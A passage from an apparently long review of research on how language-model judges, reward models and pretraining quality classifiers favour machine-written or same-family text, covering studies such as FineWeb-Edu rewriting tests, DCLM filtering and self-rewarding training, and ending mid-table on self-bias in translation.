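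On 248 of these pairs, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.370 before the researchers controlled for the human verdicts and by 0.382 afterwards. They concluded that an outside measure of quality does not weaken the effect. The check is less informative than it seems, partly because the labels are noisy and partly because of the panel's design. Every answer is judged by one model from its own family and three from other families, so good answers have a related judge exactly as often as bad ones. The human verdict on a pair is also the same for all four judges. Controlling for it could therefore hardly have changed the estimate, even if the readers had agreed perfectly. A stronger test would use pairs where human readers preferred the other answer, and check whether judges still support their own family's answer more often than unrelated judges do.

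Likelihood is more informative because it differs from judge to judge. The researchers measured how predictable the first 400 characters of every answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text, or typical probabilities of about 50% and 25%. In the full sample, sharing a family raised the log-odds by 0.299 with the other controls included. Adding likelihood as a control reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, which was still statistically significant.

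This fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference and extends it from a judge's own text to its relatives' text. It does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. Two models with similar training data may find the same text predictable and also rate it highly, without one causing the other. A judge may also find an answer predictable because it is good. Coefficients in this kind of model can also change when a variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. For these reasons, Awuni and colleagues call the 61% descriptive.

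The choice of judges affected outcomes as well as scores. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from the balanced panel of four in 18.5% of pairwise contests. That figure includes every changed outcome, whether the cause was family preference, position bias or ordinary disagreement between judges. A Gemma judge on its own disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because of position bias. Family preference alone would therefore change less than 18.5% of outcomes, though how much less is unknown.

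### Human and machine descriptions of the same thing

Every answer in the four-family panel came from a model, so the panel cannot show whether judges also share a preference for machine-written text over human writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, tested this by adapting a method from research on hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under names that suggest different backgrounds. They asked a model to recommend one of two products, or to choose one of two papers for a literature review. The two options were the same product or paper, described once by a person and once by a model. Since neither option was better, a consistent preference had to come from the description.

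The researchers tried to give the human and model writers the same facts. GPT-4 reduced each human product description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list. For the papers, the model received the full text without the abstract and wrote a new abstract. At first, its abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones, so the researchers added a word limit.

An expanded version appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. It added film summaries and used five models as both writers and choosers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed its results from the 21,828 valid choices in the public data. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 36% of the time, while the five models chose them 77% to 95% of the time. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the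 figures were 29% for people and 55% to 76% for models. Across both writers, the gap between models and people ranged from 26 to 59 points. Averaged over all 25 combinations of writer and chooser, the models picked the machine text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for paper abstracts and 63% for films.

The case for a bias depends on the human baseline, because people might prefer the machine text too. In the 2024 version, the human judges were a small group of research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues described that baseline as preliminary. The human judges could answer that they had no preference, and the reported shares count those answers in the total, although they leave out invalid answers by models. Without the undecided answers, the human judges' support for GPT-4's product descriptions rises from 28% to 30%, which barely changes the gap between them and the models. Their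 support for GPT-4's abstracts rises from 60% to 65%, while the eight models tested chose those abstracts 52% to 82% of the time. People therefore shared much of the preference on abstracts, and Laurito and colleagues called that experiment inconclusive. PNAS later published a letter about the study and a reply that discusses the datasets and the human judges.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in summaries. Nine mostly small judges, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, chose between human and machine summaries of about 100 words, and a choice counted only if the judge made it whichever summary came first. All nine rarely chose the human summary. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge showed much the same preference for summaries by a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. This is hard to explain as judges favouring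 their own family, since Mistral and Gemma come from different developers.

The preference for machine summaries weakened as their wording came closer to that of the human summaries. To create very similar pairs, Fang and colleagues had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases intact. With these pairs, most judges chose by position and showed little preference for the machine's text. Machine authorship was therefore not enough to produce a preference unless the text also differed noticeably from the human version. The experiment had no human readers, so it cannot rule out that the machine summaries were better.

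### The missing premium for a model's own text

The five models in the PNAS study both wrote and chose descriptions, so its results can also be used to test whether each model favoured its own descriptions over other models'. Żatuchin separated three effects: how attractive a writer's text was to every chooser, how often a chooser picked machine text in general, and how much more often a model picked its own text than those two effects would predict. This last effect, the own-model premium, is the average share in the five own-text combinations minus the average in the other twenty. Awuni and colleagues calculated their 6.7 points the same way, using model families instead of individual models.

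The premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films, or 1.9 points for all three together. To test whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "own" for each writer. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.14). Tested separately, films came closest to significance (p = 0.07).

An experiment can also fail to find a significant effect because it was too small. Żatuchin's simulations suggest that this one had an 80% chance of detecting an own-model premium of 3.4 points and a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the premium runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points. The data are therefore evidence against a large premium but are compatible with a small one.

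Treating every choice as independent would have led to the opposite conclusion, with a pooled premium almost four standard errors above zero. Żatuchin rejected that approach because the shares varied too much between combinations of writer and chooser. Even after allowing for each writer's and each chooser's general tendencies, the variance was about four times what chance in single choices would produce. The combination is therefore the right unit of analysis. The film results were the noisiest. In three runs with the same prompts, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Collecting more choices per combination does little to reduce this kind of noise, so a larger study would gain more from adding models. Żatuchin discloses an interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recalculate the figures from the public counts.

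Position bias could have hidden a preference for a model's own text in particular cases. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models' descriptions, but its choices followed position in 72% of cases on its own descriptions and 26% on the others. When Żatuchin counted only items where Llama made the same choice in both orders, the difference became 1.9 points in favour of its own text. But across the four sets of results that allowed this check, removing choices that followed position left the average difference almost unchanged.

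### How both results can hold

The lift of 6.7 points and the premium of 1.9 are closer than they look, because the two experiments measure favouritism differently. In the four-family panel, a Llama judge that favours its own family raises Llama's score and also lowers Qwen's whenever the two compete, so the judges that serve as Qwen's baseline are not neutral. If each judge adds a fixed bonus g to its own family, the algebra above makes g three quarters of the corrected lift, or about 5 points. The lift is therefore a third larger than the bonus. This doesn't happen when a model's text competes with a human description, because the opposing text doesn't belong to another judge's family. A bonus of 5 points is still slightly above the upper end of Żatuchin's interval, but the uncertainty in both estimates leaves room for a common value.

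The tasks differ too. Short descriptions of the same product from the same list of features leave little room for a model's habits, while open-ended answers can vary in content, structure and length. A table from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin re-analysed, suggests that content matters. In that study, models answered questions using two passages, one written by a model and one found by a search. The own-model premium was 14.8 points, across only four models. A model's own passage tends to repeat what the model already treats as true, so the premium may reflect agreement with the content and have little to do with style. Passages from related models had nearly as large an advantage as the model's own.

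The PNAS study provides little evidence on whether judges favour their own family, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models that shared a developer. Each chose the other's text slightly less often than expected, but two combinations per dataset are too few to rule out a preference within the GPT family. Other studies do find family preference. In a clinical test that Żatuchin cites, which used physicians' ratings as the standard, judges favoured models from their own family by 6.6 points for GPT and 11.5 points for Gemma.

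A family bonus of about 5 points and a shared taste for machine text can therefore coexist. The shared taste was far larger on product descriptions, where models' preferences differed from people's by 26 to 59 points. It mainly distorts scores when machine text is compared with human text. If both answers are machine-written, both benefit from it, so it mostly cancels out and the family bonus has more influence on the result. A judge from an unrelated family avoids the family bonus but can still have the shared taste. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither shows how large these preferences are in the models developers now use as judges.

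### Reward models and their base models

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model, called its base model, so it could inherit a preference for the base model's writing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 977 prompts, each with answers from eight language models. The reward models came from three lines, Llama, Qwen and Tulu, the last of which is a series from the Allen Institute for AI. Reward models score on different scales, so the researchers converted the scores to ranks. They then compared the ranks the three groups gave the same writer, which removes the effect of the writer's general quality, as the corrected measure does in the four-family panel.

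Each group ranked answers from its own line higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant. Training data also affected the rankings, since reward models trained on preferences collected for Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher. The preference for the base model's line remained within each set of training data.

The Tulu result indicates that at least part of the preference comes from training after pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. If pretraining alone created the preference, reward models built on the two should treat their answers alike, but they did not.

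Developers have a practical reason to keep the reward model and the student in the same line. In the same paper, Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with 17 different reward models. The nine competent ones from the Tulu line, whose training prompts were similar to the student's, raised its average benchmark score from 54.1 to about 60. Three reward models built on Llama Instruct scored higher as judges but raised the student's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Staying within the line does not automatically inflate the student's reward in a harmful way, because this training compares the student's answers only with one another. A bonus that all the answers receive equally has no effect, so a preference can influence the student only if some answers fit it better than others.

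In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour the styles of particular language models. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to ten language models. An answer counted as close to one model's style if it was more predictable to that model than it typically was to the other nine. They then correlated this closeness with the scores from five reward models. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. The largest correlation for a single style was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14%.

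All five reward models had their strongest positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including the two built on Llama 3.1. For those two, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 with Qwen's style, compared with 0.11 and 0.19 with Llama 3.1's. This may reflect a shared preference for Qwen's style, or answers close to that style may simply have been better. Comparing styles within one reward model cannot separate these explanations, and a judge's raw support for its own family has the same weakness.

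Comparing how different reward models score the same style avoids that problem, and the figures from Fein and colleagues allow this comparison. Closeness to Llama 3.1's style correlates at 0.11 and 0.19 with the scores of the two Llama-based reward models, and at 0.17 and 0.10 with those of the two based on Qwen3. Closeness to Qwen3-8B's style correlates at 0.06 with the scores of the reward model built on Qwen3-8B, no higher than for either Llama-based one. These figures show no consistent preference for the base model's style. They do not contradict the preference that Malik and colleagues found, because text that is predictable to a model is not always text that it wrote, and a slight preference could easily go undetected with only five reward models, three of which shared a training recipe.

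## Quality classifiers that choose pretraining text

Quality classifiers come much earlier in training than reward models, and they filter web pages written mostly by people. A model family's preferences can still influence the next model this way, but only if the classifier learns them and the web contains text that matches them.

### From an opinion to a filter

Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes regular snapshots of billions of web pages, and most open training sets start from these. Hugging Face cleaned the English pages into a dataset called FineWeb. In 2024, to select a smaller set called FineWeb-Edu, it had the language model Llama 3 70B Instruct score about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for how educational they were. The prompt told the model to give a page one point for some information on an educational topic and to add further points for coherence and usefulness in teaching.

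Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to predict Llama's scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how the classifier starts from an embedding model with 110 million parameters; Llama has more than 600 times as many. An embedding model turns a page into a list of numbers, and pages with similar content get similar lists. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the sums come close to Llama's scores. Keeping only pages the classifier scored 3 or higher removed about 92% of FineWeb's text.

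The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens as input, about a page of print. If Llama scored long essays higher when their argument was completed only at the end, the classifier could not reproduce that preference. Tone, word choice and layout show in almost any 512 tokens, so the classifier probably reproduces a preference for style better than a preference for substance. A small preference changes the outcome only for pages near the cut-off, so an extra 0.3 points admits a page that would have scored 2.8 but not one that would have scored 1.

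DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project by a large group of universities and companies, did not use ratings. Its developers trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and short word sequences, to tell good text from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) reports that the good examples came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people explain things in simple terms, and from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the answers in OpenHermes 2.5, the version that DCLM used. GPT-4 thus influenced the selection, because its answers helped define what counted as good.

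The classifier runs after simpler filters have removed most of the crawl. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran DCLM's code on a sample of Common Crawl. Simple rules about language, repetition and similar features left 13% of the tokens. Removing duplicates and applying the classifier reduced this to 2.1% of the original tokens.

Llama 2's role in filtering Llama 3's pretraining text is the clearest documented case of a language model selecting its successor's data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta described its quality requirements to the chat version of Llama 2 and had it decide whether web pages met them. Meta then trained DistilRoBERTa, a small model, on these decisions and used it to score pages at scale. Llama 2 also labelled the training examples for classifiers that identified pages with code and mathematical reasoning.

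However, Llama 2 can have written very little of the text it selected for Llama 3, because Meta released the model in July 2023 and Llama 3's training data ran only to the end of that year. If Llama 2 favoured text like its own, people must have written most of that text. Meta has not released the classifier, so outside researchers cannot test it as they have tested FineWeb-Edu's.

Developers have also begun to automate decisions beyond scoring single pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point to Nemotron-CLIMB, a 2025 system from Nvidia that searches for the best mixture of text from different subject areas. Such a search evaluates mixtures by how well models trained on them perform, so a judge's preferences have less influence than they do in a rating. The choice of tests still determines what counts as good performance.

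### What the classifiers reward

A score for educational value should depend on what a page teaches, not how it presents it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether this holds for three classifiers, using 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. One classifier was FineWeb-Edu's, and Nvidia had trained the other two in much the same way on ratings by the models Mixtral and Nemotron-4. Qwen2.5 72B rewrote each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Each classifier then scored both versions. The rise in the table below is the average score of the rewritten pages minus that of the originals.

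| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rise | Pages that went from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its results section. Both are large for a filter that normally lets through less than a tenth of the text. The researchers also sorted pages into 26 subject areas, from science to books and literature, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every one.

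It is less clear what the classifiers were responding to. The rewriting gave each page an encyclopaedic style and replaced mostly human writing with a model's. It probably also removed clutter, which a fair reader might count as an improvement. The classifiers are unlikely to have favoured Qwen's writing because of a family connection, since none of the three had learned from a Qwen model's ratings. The results would fit either a shared preference for machine-written text or a preference for tidy exposition. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people rewrite some of the pages in Wikipedia's style and a model rewrite others without changing their original style.

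To find out whether the small classifiers or the ratings behind them were at fault, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that Llama rates too generously, but the choice of pages exaggerates the gap. The researchers picked pages whose classifier scores had changed most with rewriting, then balanced the sample so that every Llama score was equally common. High scores are rare in FineWeb, so the balanced sample contains far more of them than a random one would, and some pages will have scored high only because Llama overrated them. Human ratings of the high-scoring pages would therefore average lower than Llama's even if Llama had no general tendency to overrate.

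Classifiers of DCLM's type learn from examples of good text, but Nait Saada and colleagues found that the text these classifiers select often does not resemble those examples. They built several such classifiers, each with a different set of good examples, and used them to filter a large web corpus more and more strictly. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for every set of good examples except ARC-Easy's own questions, moderate filtering improved the models' ability to predict those examples, and stricter filtering then reduced it. With two of the sets, strict filtering produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

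The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. If it is as accurate as possible, a page x gets the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good is how likely the page is among the good examples and p_web is how likely it is on the web at large. A page therefore scores high if it is much more typical of the good examples than of the web. A page that is typical of both gets a middling score, even if most of the good examples look like it. The filter works mainly by discarding what is common on the web, hence the paper's title.

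By the same formula, a classifier can favor a chatbot's style if a model wrote some of the good examples. As an invented example, suppose that half of the good examples but only 1% of ordinary web pages are in that style, and that the classifier can see only this feature. Pages in the chatbot's style score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or 0.98, and all other pages score 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or 0.34. If 24% of ordinary pages were in that style, the scores would be 0.68 and 0.40. The preference is strongest when the style is rare on the web. DCLM's pool contains only web text from before 2023, when the style was still rare. The preference weakens if a developer retrains the classifier on a recent crawl, but not if they apply the old classifier to new pages.

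The results of Nait Saada and colleagues make it less likely that a filter built on GPT-4's answers fills a corpus with text like GPT-4's, but the filter might still make a model better at predicting those answers. When the researchers divided one set of good examples into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions for the highest-scoring tenth, the examples least like web text. GPT-4's answers may well be the least web-like of DCLM's examples, in which case stricter filtering would improve predictions of them too. This is a conjecture, because the researchers divided a different set.

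Filters can also remove some varieties of English more often than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve open training corpora for African American Language, a variety with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans use. An automatic detector found it in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, but in only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational content. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety normally used on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

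The 33-fold drop is uncertain because the detector makes many errors. Three native speakers of African American Language checked texts that it had picked out of C4, an older web corpus. They found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a quality filter has good reason to drop. In the test of the 16 filters, the African American texts were about a third shorter on average, which may have affected some scores. Using Wikipedia as the standard does not seem enough on its own to make a filter disfavour African American Language, since two of the three filters that did not disfavour it had used Wikipedia for their good examples.

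Chatbots write mainstream English unless someone asks for something else. A filter that gives lower scores to other varieties therefore removes human writing and raises the proportion of machine text in the corpus, even if the filter cannot detect who wrote a document.

### Human and machine text under the same filter

A more direct test is to run human and machine text through the same filters. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with YouTube comments in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*. The human comments dated from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots were in use. The machine comments were responses to the same videos by 35 models from nine providers. Because comments are much shorter than web pages, the researchers joined short ones into longer documents. They removed duplicates, unreadable text and text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable, then scored the rest with two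 Nvidia classifiers. One was the Nemotron-based educational classifier from the rewriting experiment.

One classifier gave similar scores to human and machine comments. The other sorts documents into low, medium and high quality, and the machine comments were concentrated in the medium category while the human ones were more spread out. A developer who discards only low-quality text could therefore keep more of the machine comments than of the human ones. Keeping only high-quality text could have the opposite effect.

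The earlier filters did not consistently favour machine text either. They kept about the same share of human comments as of comments by several models that each wrote about a different aspect of the video, and a smaller share of the other machine comments. Tripto and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since repetitive text is more likely to count as duplicate.

The similar educational scores are weak evidence of equal treatment, because YouTube comments have little educational content, whoever writes them. Nearly all the documents scored near the bottom of the scale, where a preference would be hard to detect. The researchers also combined short human comments into documents of about 200 words, but aimed for only about 40 words when they had assigned a model an aspect to write about. They had removed spam and toxic comments from the human set, which probably improved its scores.

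Across the two experiments, the same classifier scored Qwen's encyclopaedic rewrites 0.41 points higher than the original pages, but gave casual machine-written comments no clear advantage over human ones. If it were responding to machine authorship as such, both kinds of machine text should have gained. The results fit better with a classifier that rewards an expository style, which models readily produce. Such a filter would favour machine text when it is explanatory, and would equally favour people who write the same way. This interpretation is tentative because all the comments scored low.

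Search systems are more like quality classifiers than chat judges are, because many of them use the same kind of small embedding model. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is built on one designed for search. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) tested search systems on collections that contained both human passages and language-model rewrites with the same meaning. Neural search systems tended to rank the rewrites higher, although both versions answered the query equally well.

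Such a preference may come from training data rather than be inherent in embedding models. A search system learns from queries paired with relevant passages. If those passages are better written than the rest, it may learn to rank fluent text higher, and machine rewriting makes text more fluent. Quality classifiers could acquire a preference in the same way, FineWeb-Edu's from Llama's ratings and DCLM's from GPT-4's answers. The embedding model only has to represent the difference in style. The ratings or examples determine whether that difference raises or lowers the score, so a developer could in principle correct the bias without changing the embedding model.

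### Machine text on the web since 2022

A classifier's preference for machine text makes little difference if the crawl contains hardly any. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much there is from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

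These figures depend on software that recognises machine text by its style, and it flags some human text and misses some machine text. The researchers estimated its error rates from texts of known origin and from pages crawled before 2022, when almost any detection had to be a false alarm. They then corrected the figures separately for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text. The corrected figures are more reliable than a raw count, but they group pages that a model wrote entirely with pages that a person wrote and a model polished.

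In August 2026, machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central sites, as measured by links from other well-linked sites, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. It was also less common on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites. A filter for educational text probably takes more from universities and public bodies than from small businesses, which would lower the share of machine text in the corpus. Favoring expository style would raise that share, and either effect could be larger.

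The net effect depends on how often machine and human text each pass the filter. If machine text makes up 24% of a crawl, its share of the filtered corpus rises to 39% when it passes twice as often as human text and falls to 14% when it passes half as often. Researchers could measure the change in share by running the same detector on a crawl before and after filtering.

Indirect evidence comes from changes in FineWeb over time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 10,000 pieces of text from every FineWeb release since 2015. On average, the share of tokens that reached the cut-off of 3 rose from 8.3% in releases before 2022 to 9.7% in releases since then. They were looking for a decline, because many good sites had begun to block the programs that collect training data, and did not explain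 the rise.

Machine text is one possible cause, since it spread over the same period and has features that the classifier seems to score highly. But to account for the whole rise, it would have had to pass far more often than human text. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 2% of pages contained machine text in February 2023 and about 11% in January 2025, or roughly 6% on average from 2022 to mid-2025. If human text still passed 8.3% of the time, machine text would have had to pass about 32% of the time for the overall rate to reach 9.7%. Machine text is more common in English, the language of FineWeb, but even if it averaged 12% of pages, it would have had to pass 20% of the time.

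The rewriting experiment, in which a new style raised about 6% of pages to the cut-off, suggests a smaller contribution. If machine text on the web had the same advantage, about 14% of it would pass, which would explain between a quarter and a half of the rise. This calculation is rough because it mixes shares of pages with shares of tokens and treats text that a model lightly edited the same as text it wrote from scratch.

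The timing also fits poorly, because the later period includes all of 2022 and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November that year. Comparing releases from before and after 2023 would be a better test, especially if the score kept rising as machine text became more common.

Changes in the crawl other than machine text could also have raised the average educational score. By September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited sites blocked Common Crawl's collector. Blocking is more common among news outlets with high factual standards than among other outlets, and over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now block it. Losing such sites should lower the score if nothing else changed, but blocking also removes entertainment sites, whose pages may have scored lower than those that remained. Among sites whose audience the researchers could classify, those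 with a strongly partisan audience supplied 27.7% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. Changes in how Common Crawl chooses pages, or in how people write for search engines, may also have affected the score. The rise is therefore compatible with a preference for machine text but provides little evidence for one.

### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues argue that developers with enough computing power would do better not to filter. A filter improves the average page but leaves fewer pages, so a large model has to train on the same text many times, and it learns less from each repetition. The discarded pages may be poor but still contain something new.

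They tested this on a random sample of Common Crawl with 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half the tokens, and the strictest, DCLM's full pipeline with its classifier, kept 2.1%. For each version, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time, measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections, and recorded the best result regardless of how much compute it took. Small models did best with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

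The researchers report the same trend separately for each of the three test collections, including FineWeb-Edu, which a model-based filter had selected, and Cosmopedia, which a language model had written. So at high compute, training on unfiltered web text worked best even for predicting text that models had chosen or written.

Adding documents made of random letters also did less harm as the models grew. Documents with their words shuffled even helped after enough training, presumably because the words that occur together still carry information. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text that does not interfere with the rest. That explanation would not apply to false statements in otherwise normal prose, since nothing marks them as junk. However, a brief search of Common Crawl found far more documents that supported the correct answers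 to test questions than contradicted them.

The evidence against model-based filters in particular is limited. DCLM's pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of the small sample, so models trained on its output had to repeat the same text an extreme number of times. The experiments with larger samples, of up to 10 billion tokens, compared unfiltered text only with the output of RefinedWeb's rules, which don't use a language model to judge text. The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew quickly with the size of the sample. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten through the largest.

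From these results they projected that DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat the part that RefinedWeb's rules keep once training reaches about 10^30 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps computers perform. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The projection extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower. It also doesn't cover when unfiltered text would overtake a corpus like FineWeb-Edu.

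If the projection is roughly right, developers will keep filtering for years, and those with smaller budgets will do so for longer. A quality classifier can also influence training without removing anything, since some developers use its scores to order the training data. If developers stopped using such scores altogether, the rating model's preferences would no longer affect pretraining, but machine-generated web text would enter the corpus in the same proportion as in the crawl. Mohri and colleagues used pages from before 2023 and leave open whether this unfiltered machine text would do harm.

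## Models that train on data they have rated themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers, scores them and trains on the result, and the updated model does the scoring in the next round. Any quirk in the model's scores therefore directly affects its own writing, whereas a quality classifier selects among pages that people mostly wrote. Because the same model writes all the candidate answers, a uniform bonus for its own text cancels out, as it does with reward models. Only scoring errors that differ between answers affect what the model learns.

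### One round of self-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 had generated the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. They called the resulting model M1.

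Each round began with new prompts that imitated the human-written ones. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote them in the main experiments, although the model in training can also write them. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the three scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and discarded ties. DPO training on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and scored answers in the same way, and training it on another 6,942 pairs produced M3.

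The scoring rubric adds one point each for qualities such as relevance, coverage and usefulness. An answer earns the fourth point only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the criterion for the fifth point also mentions an AI assistant. The instructions therefore included a preference for assistant-like text, which could influence training whenever some of the four answers sounded more like an assistant than others.

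The table shows how the three versions scored and who or what did the marking.

| Measure | Marked by | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judging: pairs ordered as people ordered them (%) | human rankings | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | answer key | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
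| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | answer key | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Factual questions, Natural Questions (%) | answer key | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | answer key | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

Both large gains in answer quality were measured by GPT-4's grades. On tests with an answer key, M3 did no better than M1 and often did slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, which were largely unrelated to those tests. The model's answers also more than doubled in average length from M1 to M3, and the researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher grades. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and they also preferred the later versions to a baseline by growing margins. This comparison is the only evidence of better answers that does not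 depend on a model judge, but the sample was small and the raters had a stake in the result.

The improvement in judging is better supported because it was measured against human rankings, but most of it came before the model had rated any of its own training data. Fine-tuning on human answers alone gave 65.1% agreement with the human rankings, adding the scoring examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3 percentage points. An outside model, Claude 2, also compared saved versions of the model during training to decide when to stop. The experiment shows that a model with a good start, some human-checked examples of scoring and an outside evaluator can improve through two rounds of training on its own ratings.

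### Why the top score is usually too high

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own output. Their self-bias is the average difference between a model's score and the true quality:

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the output's true quality).

Much of the work concerned translation from Yoruba into English. A perfect translation scores 0, each minor error subtracts 1 point, each major error subtracts 5, and the lowest possible score is −25. A human rater or, more often, BLEURT measured true quality. BLEURT is a program that compares a translation with a human reference, and its scores were converted to the same scale. A self-bias of 10 means that the model scored its translations too high by the equivalent of two major errors per sentence.

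A judge that is lenient with everyone would show this too, so it is not quite self-preference as defined earlier. As a partial check, the researchers had three models paraphrase translations by an unrelated system. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the original translations too low. Their bias rose after they paraphrased the translations, mainly because the paraphrasing made the translations worse but the models scored them as better.

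In the main experiment, each model criticised its own translation, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if its own score went up. After ten steps, self-bias, measured against a graduate student's scores for 50 examples, had grown from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, although they became more fluent according to another automatic measure. One source sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 translated it as rats without diabetes that had developed it, and scored this at −11, the same as the human rater. Two rewrites later, the mistake remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0.

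Self-rewarding selects among several samples instead of rewriting one, so Xu and colleagues also had each of three open models pick the best of up to 32 of its own translations. This experiment involved no training. The table shows the self-bias of the translation that each model picked.

| Samples to choose from | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
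| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
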